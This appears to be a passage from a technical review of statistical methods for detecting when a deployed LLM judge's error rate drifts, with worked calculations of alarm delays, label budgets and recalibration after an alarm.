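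Anchors also don't include kinds of items that first appear after the anchors were chosen. The judge may do badly on these new items while its anchor scores stay stable, so the operator still needs to audit current verdicts. Li pools the anchors across topics, which makes a change confined to one topic, such as computer code, harder to detect.

For an abstaining judge, the operator would also have to track the judge's confidence on the anchors. A new version that is just as accurate but more confident would accept more verdicts at the same threshold, including more wrong ones.

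| What changed | Judge's output on anchors | New human labels on anchors |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Shifts | Match the old ones |
| The incoming items | Stays the same | Match the old ones |
| The human standard | Stays the same | Differ from the old ones |

The third check, auditing accepted verdicts, shows whether the change does any harm. Production teams that already hold weekly human reviews could include a few old anchors in each batch.

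Li's baseline is exact only if the judge gives an item the same score every time. This held in the experiments because they reused stored scores. A live judge's scores can vary between calls, and its long-run average will then differ slightly from a baseline measured once. A test that runs long enough will eventually report that difference as a change. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the problem, and the operator could also test only for shifts above some minimum size.

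### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the high band's error rate rises from 2% to 8%, and people audit 30 of its 600 accepted verdicts a day. A betting test against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 5% starts with a wealth of 1 on the day of the change. With the best constant bet, an audited error multiplies the wealth by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. The expected growth per audit is

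0.08 × ln 1.6 + 0.92 × ln 0.968 = 0.0376 − 0.0295 = 0.0081.

At δ = 5% the wealth must reach 20. Dividing ln 20 = 3.00 by the unrounded growth gives about 371 audits, or a little over 12 days. The judge makes 48 errors a day in the band, or about 590 before the alarm, and the auditors see only about 30 of them. The exact average is about 20 audits higher, because the last error usually takes the wealth above 20. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 days.

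This calculation assumes that the test began on the day of the change. If it had already run for 50 days at a 2% error rate, its wealth would have shrunk to almost nothing, and the alarm would take about five months. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this problem by combining e-processes that start at successive times. In the CUSUM version, named after a classical method, each audit changes the wealth M to

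new M = factor × max(1, old M).

Wealth lost during a long good period therefore doesn't delay the alarm, which comes no later than that of a test started on the day of the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which adds up the restarted processes instead.

Restarting weakens the guarantee against false alarms. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey, gives two measures for change detectors: the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. With a threshold of A, an e-detector guarantees an average of at least A observations before a false alarm. For A = 20, that minimum is less than a day of audits, but it applies to the worst safe case, a true error rate of exactly 5%. If the rate stays at 2%, the chance of a false alarm within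 a year is below 4% in this example.

An operator who wants a 5% limit for every safe error rate could start a new test each day for a year and divide δ equally among the 365 tests. This raises the required wealth from 20 to 7,300 and triples the average delay to about 37 days. If the limit must hold forever, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

These delays also assume a constant 30 audits a day. Cao proves that when a monitor decides from past labels alone when to request new ones, its worst-case delay is, to first order, at least

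ln A/kl(r, α) + 1/b items,

where r is the new error rate and b is the label rate in normal times. The second term is the wait for the next label. For r = 8%, α = 5%, b = 5% and A = 20, the sum is 391 items, less than a day of high-band traffic. The bound is far below 12 days because it limits labels only while the judge is safe, so the monitor may label everything once it has grounds for suspicion. The formula is asymptotic, and whether any such rule attains it is an open question. Still, the gap is a good reason to audit more as soon as the wealth starts to rise.

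A rule can also request extra labels when inputs look unusual. In Cao's simulation, such a rule kept the delay near 1,300 rounds as the label budget shrank, while the delay of the fastest of 12 rules based on past labels grew from 4,692 to 20,601 rounds. But the harmless shift in Washington, D.C. made the input-based rule request more than 99% of labels. It also reacted poorly when errors rose but the inputs looked normal. In one test with a very small budget, it missed the change in all 500 runs within 200,000 rounds.

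### Adding predicted labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to shorten the delay with predicted labels. A second model labels the unaudited items, and the audited ones correct its average bias, as in AAELI. The monitor computes a lower bound, valid at all times, on the average risk since deployment, and an upper bound on the risk measured before deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities, however poor the predicted labels are.

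In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 predicted ones. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with predicted labels and step 530 without them. Better predictions brought the alarm earlier. It came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 predicted the labels, and at step 509 when a model with three billion parameters did. The tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who tolerated less risk of one would wait longer.

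The gain depends on how closely predicted errors match real ones. Predictions reduce the variance of the estimate but widen the range of values it can take, and the confidence bound has to allow for that range. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay. For the high band, with the most favourable settings and δ = 5%, the formula gives a delay of about 620 audits without predictions. A predictor whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones reduces this to 590, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 470. The best betting test needs about 371 audits without predictions, so in this example a better test saves more audits than a second model does.

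An average taken since deployment dilutes a recent change, as does the average in B-PAC's theorem for changing data. If the error rate is 2% for 50 days and then rises to 8%, the average takes just over 50 more days to exceed 5%. Zhang and colleagues intend their monitor for lasting deterioration, so an operator who wants faster alarms would have to start new averages regularly.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where labels arrive occasionally and the operator can't request them. Its test replaces each missing label with a set of plausible labels and uses the one that gives the least evidence for an alarm. On forest data that gradually became harder, this test raised an alarm much sooner than one using only the true labels. The method must still account for how often the sets omit the true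 label, and labels from escalated items alone can't establish that rate for accepted verdicts.

### After an alarm

The safest first response is to escalate the whole band. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* takes this approach. When the upper bound on current risk exceeds the limit, the system stops issuing unverified predictions and moves on to stronger measures, such as restoring an earlier model or retraining. It waits a minimum time between such interventions and chooses among them partly by estimating whether the inputs, their relation to the labels or only a subgroup has changed.

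Full escalation stops the errors and produces labels quickly. If the alarm was false, the high band can be recertified in less than half a day with about 247 new labels, the same number as before. A real rise to 8% adds 36 errors for every day it goes unnoticed. If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, a false alarm is about as bad as eight hours of undetected drift. Most operators should therefore prefer a sensitive alarm to one that almost never fires by mistake.

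The operator then has to decide which old labels to keep. After a change in the items, a new calibration set should contain only labels collected after the alarm. Labels from before the change are too favourable, and those that triggered the alarm contain unusually many errors. After a change in the judge, the old human labels are still usable, but the old threshold is not. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) reports a test in which a smaller model replaced the one that scored candidate answers. With a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, 16.4% of answer sets omitted the right answer, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating kept the share at 9.9%.

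Dubey and Huo also require the operator to choose the new configuration before drawing the labelled items that will certify it. Someone who edits a prompt until it does well on the calibration set can't use the same set to certify that prompt. This problem doesn't arise if a supplier changed the judge without access to those labels.

Because every new certificate could be wrong, Dubey and Huo count each attempt against a single error budget, including attempts that the operator discards. In one of their schedules, each attempt's share of the budget shrinks in the same way as CSA's shares do over its epochs. If certificates receive half of a 5% budget, even a band with no errors needs 82 labels for the first certificate and 172 for the tenth.

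The alarm process can continue from one certificate to the next without restarting. Dubey and Huo run one wealth process across all configurations and bet that errors exceed the limit certified for the configuration in use. In a simulation with a new certificate every 100 questions and an error rate four points too high, it detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two versions that restarted at each certificate and divided δ among the restarts detected it in only 0.6% and 4.5% of runs, because 100 questions rarely contained enough evidence for an alarm.

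Their guarantee ends at the first alarm, however, and they leave recovery as an open question. After the operator repairs the system, the old wealth is evidence about a fault that no longer exists, so the alarm process must restart at a wealth of 1 with a new share of δ. If alarms receive the other half of the 5% budget on the same schedule, the first process must reach a wealth of 66 to raise an alarm and takes about 17 days to detect the rise to 8%. The second must reach 263 and takes about 23 days.
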